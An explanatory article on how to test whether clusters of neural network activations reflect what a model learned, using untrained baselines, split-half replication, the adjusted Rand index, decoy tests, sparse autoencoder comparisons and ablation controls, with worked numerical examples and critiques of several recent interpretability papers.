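If an untrained network shows the same clusters, researchers can't cite them as evidence that the trained model learned the concept. The activations still form those groups, and the groups may still predict a label well enough to be useful. A trained model's later layers may even rely on structure that came from the inputs.

Clusters in the trained network may also match the labels better than those in the untrained ones. Suppose clusters separate nouns from verbs with a purity of 0.90 in a trained model and an average of 0.80 in 100 untrained copies, where guessing would give 0.50. Training then accounts for 0.10 of the 0.40 improvement over guessing. This comparison can still understate what the model learned, because the untrained copies may group repeated words while the trained model groups words with similar grammar.

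The researcher can tell these apart by testing new words that weren't in the original sample. She fixes the cluster centres, names each cluster after its most common word class, and assigns the new words to the clusters. In the untrained copies, a new word's vector has no connection with its grammar, so about half of the new words should land in a cluster with the right name. If the trained model still gets 85% right, its real advantage over the untrained copies is 35 percentage points.

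Smigaj's study of grammatical paths in GPT-2 would be a good candidate for these controls. It used separate words, so repetition can't explain the match between paths and grammar, and the trained network should easily outperform a fully random one. The random network might still show some association because GPT-2 splits less common words into pieces, and words with the same ending can share a piece. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the 12 layers would be a harder test, since the embeddings may already separate nouns from verbs. If the paths matched grammar equally well under that control, we would learn about GPT-2's vocabulary but very little about how its layers process a word.

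## Do the clusters recur, and do other measurements agree?

Comparisons with untrained and randomised networks help show whether training produced a set of clusters. But the same clusters might not appear in another sample of inputs or under a different kind of measurement.

A score calculated from the distances that k-means minimises partly measures how well the algorithm minimised them. Evidence that k-means didn't use is more convincing. It could come from new inputs, the model's output, a reader who doesn't know the cluster assignments, or a method that looks for structure in another way.

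### Clustering two halves separately

In split-half replication, the researcher divides the inputs at random into two halves and clusters each half separately. She then assigns each input in the second half to the nearest cluster centre from the first. This gives two groupings of the second half, which should agree if the clusters recur. *Cross-Study Replicability in Cluster Analysis* (2022) applies the same idea to two separate datasets. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) puts 70% of the data in the first part and uses a random forest, trained to predict the first part's clusters, instead of the nearest centre to assign the rest.

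As in cross-validation, all tokens from one response should stay together in the same half.

Suppose the second half contains 20 words.

| | Cluster 1 (second half) | Cluster 2 (second half) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 (first half) | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Cluster 2 (first half) | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

Cluster 1 in one grouping corresponds to cluster 2 in the other, so 17 of the 20 words match. With a dozen clusters it would be harder to decide which ones correspond. The Rand index avoids this problem by comparing pairs of words. Two groupings agree on a pair if both put the words together or both keep them apart. The 20 words form 190 pairs, and the groupings agree on 139 of them, or 73%.

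Random groupings of these sizes would agree on about 50% of pairs, so 73% is less impressive than it looks. *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era* (2011) gives the general way to correct an index for chance:

adjusted index = (index − expected index) / (maximum index − expected index)

The result averages 0 for random groupings and is 1 for identical ones. For the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which Hubert and Arabie introduced in 1985, this becomes

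ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs of words that both groupings place in the same cluster. A group of n words contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the four cells of the table give S = 0 + 36 + 28 + 1 = 65. The first half's clusters contain A = 45 + 45 = 90 pairs, and the second half's contain B = 36 + 55 = 91. The expected number is E = A × B / 190 ≈ 43.1, and M is the average of A and B, 90.5. The ARI is 21.9/47.4, or about 0.46. It is much lower than the 85% match between words because random assignment would match about half the words.

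The ARI can also compare clusters with labels. *Clustering Future Scenarios Based on Predicted Range Maps* (2021) uses it to test whether clusters of climate scenarios correspond more closely to emissions pathways or to the climate models behind them. A researcher could likewise test whether activation clusters correspond more closely to grammar or to meaning. However, the ARI penalises a grouping that is finer than the labels. If İrsoy and Alpaydın's 30 clusters of handwritten digits were equal in size and each contained images of only one digit, the ARI would still be only about 0.47.

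### Prediction strength and the silhouette score

An average over all pairs can hide one unstable cluster among several stable ones. Tibshirani and Walther (2005) instead calculate, for each cluster in the second half, the share of its pairs that stay together when assigned to the first half's centres. The lowest share is the prediction strength. In the table, 28 of the 36 pairs in the second half's cluster 1 stay together (78%), as do 37 of the 55 in cluster 2 (67%), so the prediction strength is 0.67. Tibshirani and Walther suggest using the largest number of clusters for which the value stays above 0.8 or 0.9.

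The silhouette score needs only one clustering. For each point it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other points in the same cluster and b is the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. Take the numbers 1, 2, 6 and 7, in clusters {1, 2} and {6, 7}. For the number 1, a is 1 and b is 5.5, so s is 4.5/5.5 ≈ 0.82. The average over all four numbers is 0.80. For the evenly spaced numbers 1 to 8, cut between 4 and 5, the average is still 0.54. The score does fall to 0.2 for the two numbers next to the cut, so the individual scores reveal more than their average.

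### Why an arbitrary cut can be stable

Suppose a researcher draws random numbers from a single normal distribution and runs the split-half test with two clusters. The data contain no groups, but k-means cuts both halves close to the middle. With 1,000 numbers in each half, the two cuts are typically about 0.06 standard deviations apart, and only 2.4% of the numbers fall between them.

| Numbers in each half | Approximate ARI |
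|---|---|
| 100 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.97 |

The prediction strength with 1,000 numbers per half would also be about 0.91, high enough to pass Tibshirani and Walther's cutoffs. A larger sample makes the cut even more stable because it gives a more precise estimate of the middle of the distribution.

This happens because the numbers vary in only one direction. If the points formed a round cloud in two dimensions, k-means could cut it equally well at any angle, and the ARI would average about 0.33. In a round cloud with 100 dimensions, the average would be close to 0. Activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, so k-means is likely to cut across the longest direction each time. A high ARI may then reflect only the shape of the cloud, not gaps in it.

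Real groups can also fail the test. Suppose the data contain three equally large, well-separated groups, each the same distance from the other two. With k = 2, k-means has to merge two of them, and each pair is equally likely. It will merge different pairs in the two halves of the data about two thirds of the time, and the ARI will then be only 0.10. With k = 3, the ARI would be close to 1. Researchers should therefore try several values of k before they conclude from a low ARI that the clusters don't recur.

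Researchers can get a better baseline for a high ARI by simulating normally distributed points with the same covariance as the activations and running the same split-half test on them. If the activations score 0.91 and the simulated points score 0.90, the stability is not evidence of separate groups.

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* also describes a version that repeats the split many times and records how often each pair of inputs shares a cluster, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). This identifies inputs whose assignment is uncertain, but the repetitions aren't independent replications, because two random samples that each contain 70% of the inputs have about 70% of their members in common.

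Researchers can also test whether clusters recur in a second network trained from a different random starting point. They can cluster the same inputs in both networks and compare the groupings using the ARI, which needs only the cluster assignments. They can't reuse the first network's cluster centres, because the dimensions of the two networks' activations don't correspond.

### Four measures for cluster paths

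Kroeger and Bindschaedler propose four measures for judging cluster paths.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Complexity | Number of possible paths |
| Weighted purity | Share of inputs that belong to the most common class on their path |
| Path agreement | Average share of layers in which an input keeps its cluster after a disturbance |
| Faithfulness | Share of the network's answers that a classifier can predict from the path |

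They used these measures on their network for recognising five hair types in celebrity photographs from the CelebA collection. They clustered 10,000 training images at four layers. The main results are 90% faithfulness and 96% path agreement when they added random noise to the images.

Complexity depends more on the researcher's settings than on the network. Five clusters in each of four layers allow 625 paths, whatever the network has learned. The images followed 131 of these paths, and the 40 most common covered 93% of images. The number of paths followed is more informative about the network, but it needs to be compared with the number in shuffled data that keeps the similarity between layers. Purity needs to be compared with the mix of classes, and also with shuffled labels if many paths contain only a few inputs.

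#### Predicting the network's answers

For faithfulness, Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a random forest on 80% of the paths and tested it on the remaining 20%.

| Clusters available to the classifier | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Last layer only, 5 clusters | 71% |
| First three layers only | 78% |
| All layers, 5 clusters in the last | 81% |
| All layers, 10 clusters in the last | 88% |
| All layers, 15 clusters in the last | 90% |

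The last layer consists of the network's five output scores, and the network's answer is the hair type with the highest score. A classifier given the scores themselves would predict that answer correctly every time. More clusters describe the scores more precisely, so the rise from 81% to 90% is largely what we would expect from any network. The 78% from the first three layers is more informative, because those clusters don't contain the answer directly.

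Even the 78% should be compared with a baseline. If the network answered "black hair" for 40% of the images, a classifier could reach 40% by always guessing "black hair", without looking at the paths. Adjusting the 78% for chance, as the adjusted Rand index does, would then give (0.78 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.63. Kroeger and Bindschaedler don't report how often the network gave its most common answer.

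The correct labels are a much harder baseline to beat. The network classified 90% of its training images correctly, so someone who knew only a person's labelled hair type could predict the network's output 90% of the time. The most detailed paths do no better. They may still contain information about the network that the labels lack, and testing whether they predict its mistakes would show this. If they do contain such information, they should help predict which images labelled "brown hair" the network classifies as blond.

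#### Keeping the same path under noise

The 96% agreement appears in the paper's abstract without a noise level. In the experiment, agreement was at least 97% for noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.10, 90% at 0.25, and below 40% at 0.50 and above.

Two unrelated images would agree in 20% of layers on average if the five clusters were equally large, and in more if they weren't. Agreement after a small disturbance easily exceeds that figure, because most points stay in their clusters wherever the boundaries lie. For example, if we split a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 at its mean, then add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 96.8% of the values stay on the same side. High agreement therefore doesn't show that the clusters are distinct. The researcher could compare it with the agreement for clusters built around randomly chosen centres.

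Agreement is also averaged over layers, which can make paths look more stable than they are. With four layers, 96% agreement means that between 84% and 96% of images kept their entire path. The share is 84% if each affected image changed cluster in only one layer, and 96% if each changed in all four.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler argue that paths reveal drift in a network's internal representation earlier than accuracy does. When they shifted images by up to 5% of their width and height, agreement dropped to 81% while the reported accuracy was 91%. This accuracy seems to measure how often the network's answer stayed the same, because it is 100% for undisturbed images even though the network gets only about 86% of validation images right. We would expect paths to change before answers, because a path can change at any of four layers, each divided into five clusters, while the answer changes only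 if a different hair type gets the highest score. Comparing against random centres would again show whether these particular clusters give any extra warning.

They attribute the largest drops in agreement mainly to rotation and scaling, but their measurements suggest that the shifts were mainly responsible. Rotating images by up to 10 degrees and scaling them by up to 10%, without shifting them, left agreement at 87%. One of the four layers records features separately for each position in the image, so moving a face could change its cluster in that layer even if the network detected the same features.

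#### Detecting unfamiliar images

Another outside check is whether paths are useful in practice. Kroeger and Bindschaedler tested whether rare paths identify images unlike the network's training images. For the CelebA network, path rarity ranked a familiar image as more typical than an unfamiliar one about 97% of the time, compared with 94% for the best of three existing methods.

This supports using rare paths as a warning sign, but we learn little from it about the hair-type paths. For this experiment they replaced each activation with six summary numbers, such as its mean and variance, and grouped those with a different algorithm. They also chose the number of clusters using one of the seven sets of unfamiliar images, a collection of random images.

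### Can a judge tell a cluster from a decoy?

People usually interpret clusters by reading examples, and it is easy to find a theme after the fact. A decoy test makes the reading blind. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba language model, the experimenter collected nearly 25 million token activations at layer 20, used k-means to divide them into 64 clusters, and split those further into 2,048 smaller ones.

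The judge was another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In each of 500 trials, it received two sets of 20 text snippets, with one token marked in each. One set came from a single cluster, and the decoy set contained one snippet from each of 20 other clusters. The judge identified the real cluster about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The same judge identified features from a sparse autoencoder only about 79% of the time. The cluster test used the 20 activations nearest to each of 64 centres, out of about 161,000. The autoencoder had 65,536 features and a smaller sample, which left about 39 examples per feature, so the top 20 included many weak ones. This could explain the lower score, as the experimenter acknowledges, so the result doesn't show that clusters are more coherent than features.

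The high score has a similar explanation, since the 20 nearest neighbours of almost any activation are likely to have a lot in common, often including the marked token itself. The judge might score just as well if the experimenter picked 64 activations at random and showed it the nearest neighbours of each. The snippets also come from the centre of a cluster, so the test can't show whether the cluster's boundary is arbitrary.

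The judge's accuracy was already near its maximum with 64 clusters and hardly improved with 2,048, so we can't use it to decide which number is better. When the experimenter split a cluster of verbs in two, "is", "was", "are" and "be" all appeared in both parts. The split looks arbitrary, but each part could still pass a test in which most decoys come from unrelated clusters.

The 500 trials also drew on only 64 clusters, so each cluster supplied the real set about eight times on average. For a claim about clusters in general, each cluster should count once.

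A harder test would use decoys from the neighbouring cluster with the same marked tokens as the real snippets. For example, the judge might have to distinguish "in" after a verb from "in" at the start of a sentence. The real snippets should be a random sample of the whole cluster, including its edges.

The same precaution would help when a language model names the clusters. Kroeger and Bindschaedler grouped images by the path they took through a vision transformer, then asked GPT-4o-mini to name the visual motif that most clearly distinguishes each group. They worded the prompt as if every group had such a motif. They could have mixed in randomly assembled groups to see whether GPT-4o-mini named those just as confidently.

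### Do clusters match sparse autoencoder features?

Agreement between two methods is more convincing if they use different information. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) grouped 780,000 tokens in context using susceptibilities instead of activations. They made many small changes to the weights of Pythia-14M, a very small language model. Roughly speaking, a susceptibility measures whether changes to one component that affect the model's overall error also affect its error on a particular token. Each token has 32 susceptibilities, one for each component.

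The clustering method linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours and searched for sets of tokens with low conductance, the share of a set's link weight that leads outside it. This method can leave tokens unassigned. It found 510 clusters, averaging 976 tokens each, that together contain about 64% of the tokens.

They then looked for matching sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M, because no trained autoencoders were available for the smaller model. For up to 30 examples from each cluster, they checked whether a feature was unusually active at the token in question, compared with the surrounding 60 tokens. A feature matched if it was unusually active in at least 80% of the examples. They found a match for 259 of the 510 clusters, or 51%.

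#### What match rate would chance give?

Gordon and colleagues don't report a match rate for random groups of tokens, but it would probably be close to zero. "Unusually active" means roughly in the top tenth of the surrounding tokens. If a feature passed that test for a random token 10% of the time, its chance of passing in at least 24 of 30 examples would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹. Even searching 98,304 features in three layers, as they did, would almost never produce a match.

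Random groups are a weak baseline, though, because many of the clusters consist mostly of one token. Any 30 occurrences of "and" would match a feature that responds to "and", whether or not they formed a cluster. One feature matches three clusters of "and" in lists, and another matches both a cluster of four-space indents and one of eight-space indents. These matches confirm that both methods detect the token, but not that the division into several clusters is meaningful.

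Gordon and colleagues checked whether the matched features are specific to their clusters. Most of the features were active on fewer than 5% of tokens from other randomly chosen clusters. But those clusters mostly contain different tokens, so a feature that responds to every "and" would also pass this check.

A better baseline would replace each cluster with randomly chosen occurrences of the same tokens in the same proportions. If 45% of these random groups matched a feature, the 51% match rate for the real clusters would be only weak evidence that both methods distinguish different uses of a word. If 10% matched, it would be strong evidence.

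The clusters separate asterisks used for multiplication from asterisks that mark italics, and opening from closing quotation marks. They also group different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must" and "should". One cluster contains "True" and "False" as answers to maths problems, and a single feature was active in 90% of its examples. Matches for clusters like these are stronger evidence than matches for clusters of one token.

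A missing match isn't necessarily a failure either. Several features can be active on one token, but this method assigns each token to at most one cluster, so Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match rate. Some disagreement is also likely when two methods measure different things. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) clusters a model's possible continuations of a prompt by both their meaning and the internal processing behind them, and finds groups that neither kind of information reveals alone.

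#### Coherence in larger models

Gordon and colleagues also tested whether the tokens in each cluster stay close together in five larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They recalculated the susceptibilities in each model and measured the conductance of the original clusters. The conductance was well below 1 in all five models, compared with about 1 for random sets of tokens.

Random sets are again an easy comparison. A random set of 976 tokens contains only about 0.1% of all tokens, so nearly all its links lead outside and its conductance is about 0.999. A set of only commas would probably score lower in any model that distinguishes commas from other tokens. Comparing the clusters with other sets that have the same mix of tokens would show how much of the coherence comes from the clusters themselves.

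Clustering the larger models from scratch produced between 241 and 358 clusters. The researchers suggest that measurements in larger models may be noisier, and that larger models may respond to more patterns, which would blur the clusters. Most of the patterns they found had already appeared in the smallest model. An adjusted Rand index between the models' groupings would measure how closely the clusters correspond, but computing it would require deciding how to treat unassigned tokens.

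Their main method favours changes to the weights that keep the model's error low. In their most useful control, they replaced these changes with plain random noise around the trained weights and still found 288 clusters, so the number of clusters is weak evidence for the main method. But the noise-based clusters were smaller and less varied, and they didn't separate opening from closing quotation marks. The control therefore shows which distinctions depend on the main method, but not what chance would produce, because the noise was added to a trained model.

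All the Pythia models also learned from the same text and divide it into the same tokens. If that text contains many HTML tags, the models will probably all develop something that responds to them. Finding a pattern again in a larger Pythia model suggests that it isn't specific to one network, but finding it in models trained on other text would be stronger evidence.

### Can numbers hide more than they show?

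Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn, interpretability researchers at Anthropic, would object to relying on any of these scores. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), they argue that a single number always hides most of what is happening in complex data. Their example is Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with the same means, standard deviations and correlation. When plotted, one is a noisy line, one is a smooth curve, and two owe their correlation to a single unusual point.

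Researchers in mature sciences can rely on such numbers because they know what the numbers measure and which explanations they are choosing between. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability hasn't reached that stage, because researchers still disagree about basic concepts and the right explanation may be one that nobody has proposed yet. They criticise papers that define a score, claim that it represents some property and measure it carefully without showing that the two are connected. They also describe a mistake of their own, in which they trained sparse autoencoders with a new penalty, got promising summary statistics and discovered the problem only when they looked at the features.

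They propose looking for the "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that it can't be noise or a measurement artefact. For example, Robert Hooke didn't need a p-value to show that he had seen cells under his microscope. They think such a pattern can be convincing even if the researcher picked it from hundreds of uninteresting observations.

This criticism applies to much of the evidence for clusters. Faithfulness rises as the researcher adds clusters to the output layer, and the ARI approaches 1 even for a distribution without groups. Plotting the activations along their main direction would immediately show that there is no gap. In the experiment with coloured patches, the paths' high purity for cats and dogs did not reveal the patches, which were obvious in the images.

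But clusters are a difficult case for the signal of structure, because their structure may come from the text or from k-means instead of the network. Olah and Jermyn recognise this problem in saliency maps, images that highlight the pixels that influence a network's answer. Some of these maps look impressively detailed mostly because they reproduce the outlines of the original image. Olah and Jermyn conclude that a striking pattern is convincing only if it couldn't have come from another source. Otherwise, researchers need a further argument or experiment. They also admit that researchers can very easily fool themselves with qualitative work.

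For clusters, that further experiment is usually a measurement. Heap and colleagues found features in randomised transformers that might have convinced a reader, and only comparing trained and randomised models revealed the problem.

Researchers are more likely to catch an error if they use both inspection and measurement, because the two tend to fail in different ways. A reader may choose the best examples or see a theme in any group, while a score may not track the property the researcher cares about. But both can fail on the same cluster. A cluster of "and" tokens would look coherent to a reader, recur in the second half of the data and match a sparse autoencoder feature, even if the model had learned nothing about how "and" joins two phrases.

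Gordon and colleagues combined the two approaches by reading longer examples from 30 randomly chosen clusters. In most of these clusters, more than 90% of the examples fit a single theme. Choosing the clusters at random kept the researchers from showing only the best ones. They could also have made the check blind by mixing in groups of examples with the same tokens from elsewhere in the data, then having readers rate every group without knowing which were real clusters.

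## Does the model use the clusters?

A cluster can recur in new data, match human labels and make sense to a careful reader even if no later layer uses it. Suppose a layer produces two numbers, x and y, for each input, and the network's output is 3x. If y is close to −5 for animals and close to 5 for tools, k-means will separate animals from tools almost perfectly in every sample, but changing y from −5 to 5 will have no effect on the output.

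We rarely know in advance which numbers a language model's later layers depend on. Researchers test this by ablation: they remove or overwrite part of the model and measure how the output changes. In an example from *ADAG* (2026), a language model gave the answer "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. For most clusters of neurons, setting that cluster alone to zero had little effect. But zeroing a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

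### Grouping attention heads

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, clustered attention heads rather than inputs, then ablated the clusters. The heads come from two ordinary language models, OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, and one mixture-of-experts model, OLMoE-1B-7B.

For each of 2,000 texts, Xu recorded the largest share of attention that each head gave to any single token. A head counted as "on" for the half of the texts in which this share was highest and "off" for the rest. Xu then predicted each head's state from the states of all the others, and grouped heads that were strongly related. Xu chose the number of groups that best matched existing labels for what each head attends to, such as the previous token or the first token of the text.

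In OLMoE, the groups did not match the labels on natural text, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.006. Xu suspected that heads work together differently depending on which experts process the text. To test this, Xu used k-means to divide the texts into four sets by routing, then regrouped the heads within each set. The index rose to 0.191 in the largest set, of 637 texts, and was between 0.018 and 0.083 in the other three.

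### What can ten random partitions show?

The best of four sets is more likely to show a match by chance than a single set is. Xu therefore divided the texts into four sets at random, repeated the analysis and recorded the best index. Over ten such runs, the best index averaged 0.085, with a standard deviation of 0.035 and a maximum of 0.151.

Xu reports the probability of reaching 0.191 by chance as 0.00, because none of the ten random partitions reached it. But ten random partitions can't give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09.

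Xu also reports that 0.191 is 3.05 standard deviations above the random average. In a normal distribution, a result at least this high would occur about 0.1% of the time. But ten values are too few to show that the distribution is normal, and they give only a rough estimate of its standard deviation. Using a t-distribution to account for the rough estimate raises the probability to about 0.9%. The distribution of the best of four results also tends to have a longer upper tail than a normal distribution. In a Gumbel distribution, a common model for maximums, about 1.1% of results are at least 3.05 standard deviations above the mean.

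The match is therefore probably not a fluke, but showing this without these assumptions would take many more random partitions. Even then, the random sets would differ from the real one in two ways. They contained about 500 texts each instead of 637, which makes the estimated relationships between heads less precise. They also mixed all kinds of text, while the 637 texts were much easier than the others for OLMoE to predict. Dividing the texts by difficulty, without any information about routing, might have produced an equally good match.

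### Removing the heads

Xu chose one group to test in each case, using a score that favoured larger groups (up to a limit) with strong internal relationships and consistent labels. In OLMoE, the chosen group had 22 heads across eight layers. Only two of those heads had a label, so we can learn little about the group from the index of 0.191.

The next step was to set the outputs of the chosen heads to zero and compare the effect with that of removing five random groups of the same size. The main measure was the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so a higher loss means worse predictions.

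| Model | Texts | Heads removed | Change in loss | Average change for random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Artificial | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 |
| Pythia 1B | Artificial | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 |
| OLMo 1B | Natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 |
| Pythia 1B | Natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 |
| OLMoE | Natural, the 637 texts | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 |

In OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, removing the chosen heads did more damage than removing any of the random groups. In OLMoE, removing the chosen heads lowered the loss, and the drop was even larger (1.25) on texts outside the set Xu had used to find the group. Xu concludes that this kind of clustering can be used to propose a circuit, a part of the network that carries out a particular function, but not to confirm one.

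That conclusion seems right, but the four positive results are weaker than they look. With five random groups, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. In the first test, OLMo 1B predicted the correct token in only 1% of the texts before the ablation, so its accuracy could barely fall. In the third, all ten heads were in the first two layers, and Xu doesn't say whether the random heads were too. Removing any heads from early layers may do more damage than removing heads from later ones.

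### Why might removing heads improve the loss?

A model's loss can fall without its answers improving. If the model gives a wrong token a probability of 99.9% and the correct one 0.1%, its loss is 6.9. If an ablation changes these to 99% and 1%, the loss falls to 4.6, but the top answer is still wrong. In OLMoE, accuracy on the 637 texts hardly changed, so removing the heads may mainly have made the model less confident.

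Removing a useful part can also improve a particular answer. In the example from *ADAG*, removing a cluster that suppressed certain answers raised the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 98.4%. The 22 heads in OLMoE fail Xu's test because removing them didn't cause the predicted damage, but the output clearly depends on them. Testing whether they suppress wrong answers would require texts where suppression matters.

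Xu recommends relying mainly on the correct token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. This can be misleading, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. In Pythia 1B on natural text, the correct token's logit fell by 3.00, which Xu reports as 52.5 standard deviations from the random groups. But the loss rose by only 0.05, so the overall level of the logits must have fallen by about 2.95. Xu takes the small change in loss as a sign that later layers partly reconstruct what the heads contributed, but a shift shared by all tokens would also leave the loss nearly unchanged. The drop in accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% is better evidence that these heads matter.

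### Testing the method on known mechanisms

Researchers can test whether a method identifies real mechanisms by trying it on networks whose mechanisms they already know. For example, a tool called Tracr builds such networks by translating a short program into the weights of a transformer.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) used two such networks to try out a set of formal tests for circuits. The tests check whether the circuit alone performs as well as the full model, whether performance without it is unrelated to the original model's, and whether all its connections are necessary. Both built-in circuits behaved as expected. Of four circuits researchers had found in trained transformers, one passed two tests, another passed one, and two passed none.

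A circuit passes the first two tests if the researcher finds no significant difference or relationship, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often their tests miss a real discrepancy.

*Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* tests a clustering method on synthetic models with known circuits, then applies it to small language models. Stochastic parameter decomposition splits each weight matrix into simple pieces and estimates how important each piece is for each input. The clustering method groups pieces from different layers if their importance rises and falls together. It recovered the known circuits in the synthetic models. In the language models, it found clusters that seem to track the main entities in a text or the tense of verbs. Nobody knows the correct grouping in these models, so the paper treats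 the clusters as hypotheses for later ablation tests.

A method that recovers one set of known mechanisms may fail on another. Mayner tested several ways of grouping such pieces in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, a research note from the interpretability company Goodfire. Grouping pieces that are important for the same inputs gave an average adjusted Rand index of 0.99 on 20 decompositions of small networks, but about 0 on 27 others with planted groups. Mayner also supplied the correct number of groups, which researchers don't know for a language model.

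These tests should include clusters that the network doesn't use, like the values of y in the first example. Otherwise a method that labeled every cluster as important would get a perfect score.

### Which controls does an ablation need?

Removing almost any part of a network may do some damage, so the effect of removing a cluster should be compared with the effect of removing random groups that match it in size, type of component and layer. The test also needs enough random groups, because their number limits how small the p-value can be. Shi and colleagues used 100 random circuits, which allows a p-value as low as 0.01.

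Comparison with random groups can still be too weak a test, because some components matter for almost every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks from five language models. Removing a task's circuit usually lowered accuracy more than removing random components of the same number and type. But with their main method of finding circuits, it lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing the circuits for the other tasks. A researcher who claims that a cluster handles animals should therefore also compare it with clusters for tools or vehicles, and include questions about those subjects in the test.

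Their results also show why recurrence isn't enough evidence that the model uses a set of components. On a logic task, the circuits for different examples shared most of their components, yet removing these did little more damage than removing random ones.

#### Matching the size of the change

Two groups with the same number of heads can have outputs of very different sizes, and removing the larger output disturbs the network more. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) controlled for size in networks that classify images. They replaced a block's output with its average, then compared the damage with the damage from a shuffled version of the same change. For example, if the replacement changes three numbers by 3, 0 and −4, the shuffled version might change them by −4, 3 and 0. Both changes have length 5 and occur at the same place,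 but the shuffled one no longer corresponds to what the block computed.

In the smallest version of MambaVision, removing a block reduced accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled changes reduced it by almost exactly the same amount. Without the shuffled control, a researcher would have attributed the drop to the loss of the block's computation. In DeiT-Small, another image classifier, removing some blocks reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled changes did.

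#### Removing a part in more than one way

The usual options are to set an activation to zero, replace it with its average, or replace it with its value for another input. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show that these remove different amounts of information. They place each replacement value v on a scale:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the activations for two contrasting inputs, and Δ is the second activation minus the first. On this scale, 1 is the original activation, 0 means no information about which of the two inputs was given, and −1 is the other input's activation.

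Suppose a neuron has the value 10 for a true statement and 4 for a false version of it. Replacing 10 with the midpoint, 7, gives λ = 0. Replacing it with 0 gives λ = −2.33, which moves the neuron past the false statement's value. For the false statement, zeroing gives λ = 2.33, which strengthens the original signal. Zeroing could therefore hurt answers about true statements and help answers about false ones, and an average over both might show no effect.

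Results are more convincing when they hold for several ways of replacing activations. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with averages instead of zeros and reached the same conclusions. For some tasks, Shi and colleagues found that removing the circuit did more damage than removing the whole model when they replaced activations with values from similar inputs, but not when they used zeros. Xu used only zeros and acknowledges that another method could change the results.

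### What if the ablation has no effect?

If removing a cluster doesn't change the output, other parts of the model may have compensated. In GPT-2 Small, three attention heads help complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name. The logit for "Mary" is normally 2.57 higher than the logit for "John". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three heads changes this difference by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

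Gong and colleagues look for backups by measuring the damage from removing each head, before and after they remove the original three. A head whose effect grows is a likely backup. Ranking heads by this growth placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method they tested on the intact model alone. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, matched for depth, damage and change in output, the ranking did no better than chance, so it depended on which heads they removed.

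Ahmad and colleagues explain compensation differently, arguing that some components oppose another component's signal even in the intact model. If one component adds 5 to the margin and another responds by subtracting 2, removing the first also removes the opposition, so the margin falls by only 3 without anything switching on to repair the damage. Both mechanisms may operate together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that as researchers removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one at a time, backup heads contributed more and suppressing heads suppressed less.

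A test may also be too imprecise to detect a real effect. Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that an effect is negligible. They choose the largest effect they would consider unimportant and check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. Kousar and Zia chose 0.10 percentage points before their main experiment. In the smallest MambaVision network, the average difference between the real and shuffled changes had a 90% interval from −0.044 to 0.016, well within the limit.

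That result applies to blocks removed one at a time. When Kousar and Zia removed all the blocks of one type together, the damage was between 3.7 and 8.4 times the sum of the individual effects, and much greater than with shuffled changes to the same blocks. A researcher who finds no effect from removing one cluster should therefore remove it together with likely backups, and compare the result with removing the backups alone. If also removing the cluster makes almost no difference, it probably isn't necessary for the task tested, although it may be for another.
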